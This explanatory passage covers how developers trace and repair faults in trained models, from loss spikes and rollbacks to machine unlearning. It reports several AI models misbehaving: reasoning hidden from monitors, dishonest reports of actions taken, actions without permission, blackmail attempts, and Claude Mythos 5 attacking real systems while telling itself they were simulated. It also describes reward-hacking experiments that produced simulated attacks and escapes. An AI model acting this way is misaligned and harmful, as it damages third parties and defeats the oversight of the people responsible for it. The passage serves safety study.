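A learner with only two weights makes the difficulty visible. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a model of this kind to explain loss spikes. The learner's answer is the product of its weights, w₁ × w₂. Suppose the correct answer is 1, so that the error is w₁w₂ − 1. Each training step changes the weights as follows:

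new w₁ = w₁ − step size × error × w₂

new w₂ = w₂ − step size × error × w₁

A learner with weights 1 and 1.2 gives the same answer, 1.2, as a learner with weights 0.5 and 2.4. Comparing only their answers won't distinguish them, but further training on the same example affects them very differently.

| Starting weights | Step size | Error at the start and after each of four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.20, −0.03, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
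| 0.5 and 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.20, −0.39, 0.72, −1.32, 1.58 |
| 0.5 and 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.20, −0.16, 0.11, −0.09, 0.06 |

The first learner is almost perfect after one step. The second overshoots further each time, until its error is nearly eight times its starting value. The error then shrinks as the weights move to a region where the steps no longer overshoot. The error starts to grow when the step size multiplied by (w₁² + w₂²) exceeds 2. That product is 1.2, 3.0 and 1.8 for the three rows of the table.

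The example is the same in all three rows, and nothing is wrong with it. An engineer could stop the spike in the second row by skipping the example, returning to weights like those in the first row, or taking smaller steps. All three remedies would work, so the success of one doesn't identify the cause. Developers of large models have used different remedies. *COPUS* reports that the developers of OPT, another large language model, lowered the learning rate, which sets the step size, before restarting.

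Skipping the example helps the second learner only until a similar one arrives. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, spikes likewise returned after the skipped batches. The paper also reports that one run spiked while another didn't, although the two differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

The run in *K2-Horizon* that resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint also suggests that the problem was in the model's state. About a thousand steps earlier, near step 199,555, the loss had jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers resumed from step 199,500, and more spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The checkpoint that kept failing came from the middle of this stretch, and the run got past the problem only when it resumed from an earlier one. The developers deliberately let the automatic monitor retry the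 same checkpoint indefinitely, because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back.

Large spikes may not all work like the two-weight learner. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* leaves the question open. *Initialization of Large Language Models via Reparameterization to Mitigate Loss Spikes* (2024) lists several competing explanations, including abnormal gradients in the layer that turns words into numbers and the assumptions of the training procedure.

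Learned habits show the same dependence on state. In the goblin experiments of Zhao and colleagues, how far the habit spread beyond a persona depended on what the model had already learned.

This limits what a keeper can learn from a replay. If she trains a clean checkpoint on a suspect batch and the fault doesn't return, the batch may still have been necessary for the original failure, in combination with a state that the checkpoint doesn't share. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the starting state, she would have to train from each state twice, once on the suspect data and once on harmless data. Those four runs are easy for a model with two weights but very expensive for one like Mythos Preview.

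### An error in 8% of the training episodes

Anthropic found another mistake in the training of Mythos Preview much later and did not roll the model back. Like many recent models, Mythos Preview writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and Anthropic tries to keep it away from the code that assigns rewards. Because of a technical error, that code had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The error had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

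Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it can't find the sales figures and will invent some. If the scoring code reads this and lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer inventing figures or by inventing them without mentioning it in its reasoning. Training might produce either result, and the second would make the model harder to supervise.

Exposure alone doesn't prove that this happened. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. If a program checked only whether a finished spreadsheet was correct, the visible reasoning couldn't affect the score. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score an answer as a whole, and it could have affected their scores. Anthropic accepts that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning, but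 doesn't know whether the effect on the final model was significant.

Anthropic's tests give only indirect evidence of the error's effects. On mathematics problems, Mythos Preview did as well when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so on those problems it was probably not hiding information in the exact wording. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. That suggests it had slightly more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. But Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, and neither test compares it with a copy trained without the error.

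Anthropic mentions no rollback or retraining of the three models in its accounts of the error. It disclosed the error on 7 April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview to partners. It judged that the errors it had found in its processes posed no significant safety risk in a model of this capability, but that more capable models would require a higher standard of care. Its assessment also didn't depend on the reasoning being a full record. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning shows completely and accurately how the model reaches its answers.

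A rollback would also have been much harder than in February. If the faulty episodes were spread evenly through training, the chance that the first 100 contained none would be

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024, or about 1 in 4,000

Nearly every checkpoint from the reinforcement learning would then contain some of the error, so going back to a clean one would mean repeating that whole stage. Anthropic would have done this without knowing whether the error had caused any harm.

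Even that might not have been enough, because Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous Claude models early in its training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning in this way. This would be harder to trace than the goblins, because nobody can search a transcript for thoughts a model has learned to leave out.

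Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mainly criticises Anthropic's procedures. This was at least the second independent error of its kind. A smaller one had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples in the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. Redwood thinks Anthropic should have reorganised its process after the smaller error. It estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable check for Mythos Preview in a couple of weeks.

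The arithmetic supports the first of these estimates. The error affects such a high share of samples that a clean checkpoint is very unlikely, but this also makes the error easy to find. If an inspector who knows what to look for checks 100 random samples of what the scoring code received, her chance of missing an error that affects 8% of samples is again about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also proposes an automatic test in which engineers change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. This would find the fault directly, without anyone reading the code of every environment.

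Redwood thanks Anthropic for reporting the error openly and doesn't regard it as typical of the company's safety work. It also concedes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its safety case and so had given it less priority. The post's author guesses that accidental exposure is not the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks ordinary training has a larger effect, because a model that learns to write acceptable answers may carry the same habits into its reasoning.

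Anthropic's August post describes the kind of procedural change Redwood had asked for, though it doesn't mention Redwood. The company traced the exposure to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments. It was also producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it therefore stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, which includes technical measures against exposing the chain of thought. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

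During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to training only after repair. Such faults can affect a model's behavior well outside the task concerned. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed environments later attacked simulated computer systems. Anthropic also found that reviewers in the new process had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

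The freeze could not undo what Mythos Preview had already learned from the old environments. It mainly benefited later models, much as OpenAI's filtered data came too late for GPT-5.5.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: keeping the base

A developer who finds a fault before release has an easier choice, because users can keep the version they have. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks but wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

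After GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to treat behavioural faults as a reason to stop a launch, and here it did so. It could again make that decision without diagnosing the faults, but repairing them would require a diagnosis. The repair may be difficult because the improvement and one of the faults are closely related. A model that learns to keep going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when the obstacle is a missing permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem to the Journal as a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding laziness.

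According to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, an account of the Journal's report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, OpenAI planned to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. A base model is the result of the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning shape its behaviour. Reusing it amounts to a rollback to the checkpoint between those stages, which keeps the expensive early work and lets the developers redo the later work differently.

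The plan makes sense if the faults arose in the later stages of training. That is plausible for a model that goes ahead without permission, since reinforcement learning often rewards finished tasks. But some faults come from the base model. Claude models have attempted blackmail in some situations where they acted as agents, and Anthropic believes they learned this behaviour in the first stage of training and that the later stages did not suppress it enough. Anthropic needed several months to develop a remedy. A company that returned to the same base model with such a fault would face it again, however carefully it repeated the later stages.

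OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the release came nearly two months after the company withdrew GPT-6.1. The article does not identify Astra's base model, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that it is the same one GPT-6.1 used.

The new model's behaviour doesn't settle the question. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend). However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles GPT-6.1's dishonesty about its actions, and a shared base or similar rewards in the later stages of training could explain it. The comparison is also with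 GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is more honest than the model OpenAI withdrew.

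## Claude Mythos 5: a search that found no single cause

OpenAI and Anthropic could connect most of the faults described so far with a reward, an update or a few days of training. Anthropic had no such starting point for a fault in Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In a cybersecurity test, Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The model took harmful actions against real systems while reasoning that they were simulated.

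The open connection explains how the model could reach those systems, but not why it repeatedly talked itself into a convenient, false conclusion or which part of its training taught it to reason that way.

### Three diagnoses in six weeks

Anthropic disclosed the incident on 30 July 2026, together with two others that involved different models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described all three as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the test). Anthropic had told the model that it was offline, and concluded from the model's chain of thought that it believed this. Early in the run, the model had written that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it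 took as a sign that somebody had staged the scene.

By 31 August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models themselves to its explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It still left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded the evidence. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew its first interpretation. It now thought that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards finding a simulation. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs when its only evidence was the model's own account of them.

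One test shows why the July reading was hard to defend. The researchers showed each piece of evidence that the model had received during the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of the total. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The model could therefore recognise evidence of real systems, but it almost never did so during the task.

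The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. Later, when the model had far more evidence, that rate stayed near zero for long stretches. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%).

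Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it did not replace its July claim with the opposite one. Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity, gave weak signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic treats these as inconclusive. The September assessment showed that the model's own account was poor evidence of why it acted.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors had the same weakness as the July analysis. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when run on the transcript, but about 50% when the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, the actions and their results.

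### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Much of the September assessment relies on resampling. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change one piece of what the model has just read, and let the model continue many times. They need many continuations because a model's choices vary by chance. If the model acts differently more often with the change than without it, the changed text influenced its actions.

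In about 11% of unaltered continuations from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real system, this rose to 88%, but the model still acted outside the test in about 45% of continuations, the same rate as before. Because its behaviour didn't change with its stated view, a sincere belief in the simulation can't fully explain what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of continuations.

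In another version, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started it.

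Resampling also showed that incidents that looked alike had different causes. In one of the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company. Adding further evidence of this made almost no difference. The model engaged the target in 69% of unaltered continuations and 67% of those with the added evidence. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed that it had permission, so training it to recognise real systems would not have helped.

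The third incident involved an unreleased research model, which stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that newer models might behave better. When the researchers resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of continuations. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten turns, it would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 turns. If its decisions depend on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

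None of this identifies which training caused the behaviour. Suppose the mushroom keeper covers the ring in a photograph of a death cap, and her learner's answer changes from "edible" to "poisonous". She knows that the learner relies on the ring, but not which crate it learned this from, because she has changed only the photograph and the effects of every crate are still in the weights. To test a crate, she has to train a second learner without it and show both learners the same photograph.

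Resampling is also limited as evidence of how the model behaves in general. Each continuation begins with a record of what the model has already done, and the model may simply carry on. Results from one transcript may also not hold in another. In October, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published reviews of a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project during one of AISI's tests. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In that setting, the model did not reliably stop even when AISI told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

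### Looking for the lesson in training

Anthropic examined its production models back to the Claude 4 series, and the RL training of several recent ones, to find where the biased reasoning came from. It had not been tracking the behaviour closely, so it first needed a way to measure it. The researchers built 12 simulated scenarios designed to lead a model to explain away a prohibition or a sign that a target is real. They ran each scenario five times per model, and another model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

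Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, Mythos 5 about 4, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 1.7 and 1.6. The habit was older than Mythos 5, so a single event in that model's training can't have created it. However, the average rose with Mythos 5 before falling again, and that rise needs an explanation.

Reinforcement learning (RL) was the most obvious possible cause, but Anthropic concluded that its environments did not consistently reward biased reasoning. If they had, the habit should have become more common as training went on. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. In Mythos 5, the share of such episodes was 3.4% early in RL, 1.7% in the middle and 2.0% late. In Mythos Preview it fell from 4.1% to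 2.1%, and in three other models it stayed between 2.4% and 2.9%. The scenario scores also support the conclusion, since Opus 5's average fell from 4.4 to 1.7 over its RL training.

An average like this could still hide a rare form that was growing. In 42% of the episodes flagged in Mythos 5's training, the model had reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. Only 0.5% of flagged episodes involved the excuse from the incident, that nothing here is real. Anthropic searched for that excuse separately and found that the model had used it to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about 0.025% of all Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000. Someone reading 100 random episodes would have had about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one such case.

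These episodes were concentrated in tasks where the model operated a mock website or application. Some of the tasks were faulty, so the intended solution was unavailable, and the model tried things like inventing data or guessing passwords. Within this group of tasks, the excuse fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, so RL doesn't appear to have strengthened the rare form either. The habit may have come from an earlier stage of training, but Anthropic's account includes no measurements from before RL.

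Another possibility is that the training taught an assumption that was reasonable in training but wrong elsewhere. In the mock applications, the model was right to think it was in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would explain the particular excuse Mythos 5 used, but not why it was worse than other models, which had also trained in simulations.

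Anthropic's best-supported explanation for the difference is that it left certain alignment environments out of training. These included versions of ordinary tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where a model earned the reward only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without them. It had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now calls the removal a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

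Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of these environments, because the second also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A later experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's RL training, with an average biased-reasoning score of 5.2, and trained a copy of it with a broader set of alignment environments. The copy's score improved to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, so the different training lowered the score by about 1.3 points more.

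This is good evidence that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning. But the score was already 5.2 before the two runs separated, so comparing them can't show how the biased reasoning began. Similarly, a mushroom keeper who adds 500 correctly labelled death caps may correct her learner's error regardless of which supplier caused it.

If missing training was part of the cause, that also helps to explain why the search found no cause in the data, since a search can only find examples that are there. The remedy would then be more training rather than a rollback, as with Mythos Preview's reckless actions.

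Comparing models didn't identify the cause because Anthropic had changed the mix of environments and much else from one model to the next. Anthropic is also unsure how closely the mild forms of the behavior in training relate to the severe form in the incident. It found several things that may have contributed, but no single one that fully explains the behavior.

### Producing the fault on purpose

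Anthropic also tested a suspected cause, reward hacking, by training a model in environments that allowed it. For *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own RL environments that they knew were hackable. Models had exploited some of these during real training runs, and reviewers had found the flaws in others.

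The researchers then put the model through simulated security tests. One was a simplified version of an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic reports that the model trained on flawed environments carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26% to 52%. None of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, ever carried it out. The checkpoint that Qi and colleagues started from made no unauthorised attacks in any of their simulations.

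The model was harmless in these tests before the extra training and dangerous after it, so reward hacking in training can make a model willing to carry out long series of harmful actions. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins had no such before-and-after test of the suspected reward.

It is much less clear that reward hacking caused the fault in Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 0% in the Hugging Face simulation, so it evidently didn't share the whole disposition of the experimental model, which was trained to cheat. In another simulation, the experimental model attacked outside systems after describing them as real, and its chain of thought showed a strong desire for a high score. Mythos 5, by contrast, kept arguing that its targets were not real. The experimental model also had more flawed training, because Qi and colleagues chose environments that were hackable, whereas Anthropic had tried, imperfectly,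 to keep such environments out of its production runs.

Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents. In August, Anthropic hypothesized that flawed environments were at least partly responsible, but said it did not believe cheating in training was the sole cause. A direct test would be to retrain Mythos 5 without its flawed environments and see whether the biased reasoning became less common. Anthropic's published accounts describe no such run.

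The experiment also suggests why testing before release might miss this kind of fault. The experimental model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no obvious grader or no rewarding way to misbehave.

### Fewer harmful actions and no confirmed cause

To see whether newer models had the same problem, Anthropic built a simulated security task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, it counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. The table shows the results alongside two measures from the models' training.

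| Model | Biased reasoning in training episodes, early and late in RL | "Only a simulation" excuse in certain computer tasks, late in RL | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9%, 2.6% | 0.089% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4%, 2.0% | 0.14% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 2.7% | 0.21% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 0.022% | 33% |

Neither training measure would have predicted the results in the last column. Mythos 5 finished RL with the lowest rate of biased reasoning of the four, and Opus 5 used the simulation excuse more often than Mythos 5 did. These comparisons are rough because the training mixes differed, but they give little reason to think a developer could have spotted the problem by watching either measure.

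The drop from Mythos 5's 82% to about a third is large, but it is mostly a return to normal. The other models Anthropic tested ranged from 12% to 39%, and Opus 4.6 did better than either of the newer models in the table.

Anthropic thinks that better RL environments and more alignment training explain the improvement. It made these changes without closely tracking biased reasoning, so the improvement was largely a side effect, and the company can't be sure which changes it has to keep. It had already removed useful training from Mythos 5 once, when the harm looked like ordinary variation between runs.

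Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor, itself an AI model, simulates the environment and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows, it adds, how often ordinary users create similar conditions. It also notes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Some of their failures may therefore reflect an unconvincing simulation rather than biased reasoning, although Anthropic is still concerned that the models treat harmful actions as acceptable in a simulation.

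Replays of the original incidents avoid part of this problem because the evidence in them came from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of continuations, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time. Each test covered only a single turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's actions, so the results don't show how often either would have reached that point by itself.

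Anthropic has also arranged for an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts and employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

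METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents yet. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment is separate from the investigation of the incidents. For the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. If it does the same for the incidents, outsiders may learn METR's view of the cause without being able to check it.

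## Retraining when only part of the bad data is known

Anthropic searched the training of Mythos 5 without knowing whether it contained a bad lesson. Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by corrupting a chosen set of training examples themselves. They train a model on those examples, give a repair method all or only some of them, and measure how much of the bad data a keeper has to find before retraining works.

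### When every bad example is known

If the keeper knows every bad example, she can delete them all and retrain from the start. This takes a lot of computation, but Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that there is no simple way to subtract an example's effect from a trained network. Every later update to the weights builds on that effect. The only sure way to recover the weights as they were before an example is to use a copy saved just before the network trained on it.

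Rollback to such a copy is therefore a natural benchmark for unlearning, a substitute for full retraining that takes less compute. The other benchmark is retraining from scratch without the data. Training involves chance, so each retraining run produces different weights. To account for this, Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as successful if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the data.

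Their method, SISA training (short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), prepares for such rollbacks. The developer divides the training data into shards, with each example in only one shard, and divides each shard into slices. She trains a separate model on each shard, first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each new slice. The system answers a new case by taking a vote of the models' predictions.

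Suppose there are 10 shards of 10 slices each, and one bad example sits in slice 7 of one shard. Nine of the models never saw it. The developer returns the tenth to the checkpoint from before slice 7 and repeats its last four stages without the bad example. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, the work is

stages to repeat: 7 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 34 slices

full training of one shard: 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 slices

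full training of all ten shards: 550 slices

The repair takes 34/550, or about 6%, of the original amount of training. Most of the reduction comes from the shards, which would bring it down to 10% on their own. If the bad example had been in slice 1, the slices would not have reduced it any further.

The saving shrinks quickly as the number of bad examples grows. With 30 of them scattered at random, the chance that a given shard contains none is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so nearly every model needs some retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding speeds up retraining only while there are fewer than three deletions per shard. They also describe a version for developers who can guess which data they will have to delete and place it accordingly. A mushroom keeper who distrusted one supplier could put all of that supplier's crates in the last slices of a single shard.

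In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the model's five best guesses included the right answer 19.45 percentage points less often. Each model had trained on only a twentieth of the data, which was too little for such a difficult task. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two percentage points.

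*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts this design to remove a whole class from an image classifier. An ordinary network needs complete retraining to do this.

SISA works only if the developer sets it up before training. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it for privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to delete her data and the company knows exactly which data she means. They leave out poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, arguing that repairing it requires a weaker guarantee because the model only has to regain its lost accuracy. But poisoning is harder to repair in one way, because the developer doesn't start with a list of the bad examples.

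### What the undiscovered examples do

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, study the developer who has found only some of the bad data. The quantity they vary is

identified fraction = bad examples found / all bad examples

They assume that the bad examples found are a random sample of all the bad ones, which would be true if the developer had carefully checked a random part of her data. If she checks a tenth of her records and recognises every wrong label, she will find about a tenth of the bad examples. To find 80% of them this way, she has to check about 80% of the records.

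In these experiments, a repair is meant to make the model answer correctly on the kind of input that the corruption affected, without making it worse on any other input.

Goel and colleagues corrupted two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), each in two ways. In the first, a known attack called BadNet, they added a patch of white pixels to the bottom-right corner of 500 training images (1% of the total) and gave all 500 the same label. The model then tended to assign that label to any image with the patch. In the second, they took two similar classes and gave half of the images in each the other's label, using cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the bad examples to each repair method, in steps of 10%.

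Retraining from scratch outperformed the other methods when the researchers had revealed every bad example. With the white patch, however, it brought no improvement when less than 80% of the bad examples were identified, and even at 80% it did not remove the effect. Removing that 80% still left 100 patched images among 49,600. Goel and colleagues saw similar results when they patched only 100 images (0.2% of the training data) to begin with, so the remaining images were enough for the model to learn the wrong rule again.

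With the swapped labels, retraining improved steadily as the identified fraction rose, probably because the training data also contained evidence against the error. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of cats, and after the swap half of them had the label "cat" and half "dog". Deleting half of the wrong labels leaves two correct labels for every wrong one. The data contains almost no such evidence against the white patch, because every training image with the patch has the attacker's label. Deleting 400 of those 500 images leaves 100, all with that label.

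The mushroom keeper's crate resembles the white patch in this respect. Her learner had never seen a death cap before day 30, so if she finds and deletes 32 of the 40 wrong labels, the remaining eight death caps are still all labelled edible. Adding correctly labelled death caps would provide counterexamples, which deletion can't. Goel and colleagues set that remedy aside because developers often can't obtain corrected data.

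These results contradict one assumption behind the keeper's cost rule, that a restart always works. A restart may fail if she retrains on her old records, because they still contain any bad data she missed. Rollback followed by replay may fail for the same reason, and so may SISA. OpenAI had an unusual advantage when it filtered goblins out of its training data, because it could search for the words themselves.

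Most of the faster methods that Goel and colleagues tested also train on the remaining data and fail for the same reason. On a third dataset, of lymph-node tissue with or without cancer, a method called Scrub did well against the patch when few of the bad examples had been identified. Scrub pushes the model away from its original answers on those examples. When there are only two possible answers, such as "edible" and "poisonous", moving away from the wrong one leads to the right one. With ten or a hundred classes, the model also has to find the right alternative, and Scrub did much worse.

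### Weakening the weights that carry the error

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), overcame the white patch in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when Goel and colleagues revealed only 50 of the 500 bad images. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) proposed SSD mainly for privacy requests. SSD changes the weights directly, without further training, so the model never trains on the undiscovered bad images again.

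The method first estimates how much each weight matters, once for the identified bad examples and once for the whole training set. Its measure comes from a statistical quantity called the Fisher information:

importance of weight w = average of (∂ ln p/∂w)²

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to an example's label, and the expression in brackets is the rate at which the logarithm of p changes with w. A weight is important for a set of examples if a small change to it would greatly alter the model's answers on those examples.

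SSD then selects the weights whose importance for the bad examples exceeds their importance for the whole set by more than a chosen factor. It shrinks each of these weights as follows:

new weight = old weight × min(λ × importance for all data / importance for bad examples, 1)

The number λ controls how strongly the method shrinks these weights. If the chosen factor is 10 and λ is 1, a weight that matters 40 times as much for the bad examples as for the whole set shrinks to a fortieth of its size, while one that matters 5 times as much stays the same. The whole set also includes the undiscovered bad examples, but they make up only about 1% of it, so they have little effect on the average.

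In the patch experiments, SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. It failed completely on the swapped labels. To find out why, Goel and colleagues compared how much each weight mattered for the bad examples with how much it mattered for the rest. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 with the patch, but none reached 200 with the swapped labels. This supports their explanation that the patch depends on a few specialised weights, while the confusion between two classes is spread over many.

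The ring rule might be hard to remove for both reasons. Every death cap in the records supports it, so deleting only part of the bad data would leave it in place. The learner also uses the ring to recognise good field mushrooms, so the weights behind it may not be specialised enough for SSD to single out. This is a guess based on the two experiments, neither of which covers such a case.

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to reduce the damage. They suspected that errors in the estimates of importance caused much of it. SSD divides one estimate by another, the weight's importance for the whole training set. If that second estimate is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes enormous and SSD shrinks a weight that the model needs. Potion instead measures how strongly each weight affects the overall size of the model's output. An earlier variant of SSD used the square of that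 size, which produces more extreme values.

Potion also has a new rule for deciding when to stop. It modifies more and more weights until the model's agreement with the labels of the identified bad examples has fallen to 20% of its original level. Accuracy on the remaining training data would be a misleading measure of damage, because that data still contains undiscovered bad examples. A successful repair makes the model disagree with their wrong labels, which looks like a loss of accuracy. The target is above zero because, in a set of ten classes, about a tenth of the patched images really belong to the class that the attacker chose. The model is right about those, and only further damage would change its answers.

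The table averages results over both CIFAR datasets, with 100, 500 or 1,000 patched images. The second column covers cases where 10% to 100% of the bad data was identified. It shows the model's accuracy on patched test images, scaled so that the accuracy after retraining without any bad data is 100%.

| Method | Accuracy on patched images | The same, with one bad image identified | Change in accuracy on ordinary images (second column's cases) |
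|---|---|---|---|
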